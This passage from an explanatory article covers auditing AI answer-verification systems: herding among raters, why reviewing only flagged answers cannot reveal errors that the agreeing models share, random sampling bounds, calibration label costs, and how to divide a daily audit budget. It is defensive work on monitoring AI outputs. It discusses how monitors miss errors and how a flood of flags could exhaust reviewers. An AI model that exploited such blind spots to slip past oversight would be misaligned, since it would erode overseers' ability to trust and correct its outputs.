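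Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared the public data from before and after the change, using X's algorithm to place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 users active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note fitted a rater's viewpoint and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

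Their explanation is that a rater reports a mixture of a private judgment $r$ and the expected consensus $m$:

$$a = \rho r + (1-\rho)m$$

A rater who thinks a note deserves 0.2, expects a consensus of 0.8 and gives the two equal weight will report 0.5. The reported ratings then show much less disagreement than there is. If raters give the consensus more weight on controversial notes, the platform loses the most information on the notes where independent views are most needed.

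The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. X also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, and the mix of users and topics could have changed for other reasons.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable from their usual viewpoint, even if they disagree with the majority. In later data, this lowered the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. But the method predicts ratings rather than the truth, so a rater who is consistently wrong could keep a lot of influence.

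The same incentive can arise when a developer chooses AI auditors. Keeping the ones that agree most often with the original models favours auditors that share those models' mistakes. It is safer to score auditors on cases with known answers, including some that the original models got wrong.

### Why auditing flagged answers is not enough

Even a perfectly independent auditor that reviews only flagged answers can determine how many of the flags were justified, but it can't detect cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer and no flag was raised.

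Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, work out how little such a review reveals. In their example, AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. The same arithmetic applies if a system flags 200 of 1,000 answers and 120 of those turn out to be wrong. The other 800 answers could contain anywhere from 0 to 800 errors, so the share of all errors that the flags caught is

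$$\frac{120}{120 + \text{missed errors}}$$

which could be anything from 13% to 100%. Auditing more flagged answers can't narrow that range, and neither can asking more models, since agreement doesn't reveal the errors they share.

Comparing which errors each reviewer found can help estimate how many they all missed, but it requires an assumption. Suppose that, among the errors a third reviewer missed, two others each found 30 that the other missed, and both found another 6. If each of these two is at least as likely to find an error the other found as one the other missed, then all three missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 errors. The assumption fails if the reviewers specialise in different kinds of error.

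Auditing a random sample of the unflagged answers requires no such assumption. In this example, auditing 192 of the 800 would estimate the number of missed errors to within 50, with 95% confidence. The required sample size doesn't grow with the number of models.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked both flagged and accepted claims from a system that compares AI answers with official heart-disease guidelines. Only 284 of the system's 606 flags were real errors. A doctor then reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the system's verdicts, and the estimated error rate was 3.2% (confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The system may therefore have missed about twice as many errors as estimated, or less than a quarter as many.

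### What can 300 random checks show?

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen unflagged answers and finds no errors. If 1% of the unflagged answers were wrong, the chance of this result would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

If 300 checks find no errors, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would make a clean result unlikely. After $n$ checks with no errors, this upper limit is roughly $3/n$, so getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such checks. If the 300 checks find one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

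The calculation assumes that the auditor catches every error. If it catches only a share $d$, the limit becomes roughly $3/(nd)$. If $d$ is 80%, the limit after 300 checks that find no errors is about 1.25%. If $d$ is 9.9%, as in Ghanem and Al-Bander's same-model example, the limit is about 10%. A developer can estimate $d$ by planting known errors among the answers, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

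Checking whether the probabilities are calibrated takes more labels. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, shows that with $m$ labelled answers and an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the smallest calibration error that ordinary sampling can measure reliably is on the order of

$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the gap between reported and actual accuracy can change as the reported probability changes. A useful measurement should be at least as fine as the error rate $\varepsilon$. Setting the expression equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $m = L/\varepsilon^2$, so checking a system's probabilities takes more labels as the system improves. With $L = 1$, and ignoring constant factors, it takes 400 labels at a 5% error rate and 10,000 at a 1% error rate.

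Ignoring constants, detecting a calibration error as large as $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ labels, or 100 at an error rate of 1%. A much smaller sample will often contain no errors. Choosing which probabilities to sample can reduce the labels needed for a full measurement to a similar number. One way to do this could be to set aside some audits for each range of top probability and move more of them to ranges where the results look wrong.

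Wang also proves that no method can guarantee a good estimate of calibration from outputs alone, because a well-calibrated system and a badly calibrated one can give the same answers and probabilities and differ only in how many answers are right. This is a worst-case result. In Wang's tests, higher confidence usually went with higher accuracy, so a model's confidence can still help rank its answers even though it can't be used to certify their error rate.

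### Dividing 100 audits a day

Suppose a system gives 2,000 answers a day and flags 200 of them. If 30% of the flagged answers and 2% of the other 1,800 are wrong, there are 60 flagged errors and 36 unflagged ones, though the developer doesn't know the number of unflagged errors. The table shows what 100 audits a day would find if the auditor caught every error in the answers it checked.

| Flagged answers audited | Unflagged answers audited | Errors found per day | Days to reach 300 random checks |
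|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 30.0 | Never |
| 90 | 10 | 27.2 | 30 |
| 80 | 20 | 24.4 | 15 |
| 50 | 50 | 16.0 | 6 |

Auditing only flagged answers finds the most errors in the short term but can't find any of the 36 a day that raise no flag. The 80–20 split finds 5.6 fewer errors a day, but its random checks should find about six errors in 15 days, giving an estimated error rate of 2% with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The developer can then estimate that about 36 wrong answers a day, more than a third of all errors, raise no flag, and can change the thresholds or the models.

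An 80–20 split is a reasonable starting point for a stable system. After a change of model, prompt or type of question, a 50–50 split for six days gives a new estimate quickly. The random audits should have a fixed allowance, so that a surge of flags, whether from a fault or an attack, can't use up all the reviewers' time.

Auditors should first check the flagged answers where an error would do the most harm. An answer with a 30% chance of being wrong, where an error would do 10 units of harm, has an expected harm of 3 units. An answer with only a 2% chance of being wrong has an expected harm of 20 units if an error would do 1,000 units of harm. High-stakes answers may therefore deserve an audit even without a flag.

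If the developer checks some unflagged answers more often than others, the estimated error rate has to weight each group by its share of all unflagged answers. Suppose 100 of the 1,800 unflagged answers are high-stakes, and half of the random checks go to them. If 5% of the high-stakes answers and 1.8% of the rest are wrong, a simple average of the checks would give an error rate of 3.4%, while the weighted average gives the correct rate of about 2%.

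Flagged and unflagged answers should go into one shuffled queue, with the flags and votes hidden. An auditor who knows that an answer was not flagged may expect it to be right and check it less carefully. For short questions, the auditor can write an answer before seeing the system's.
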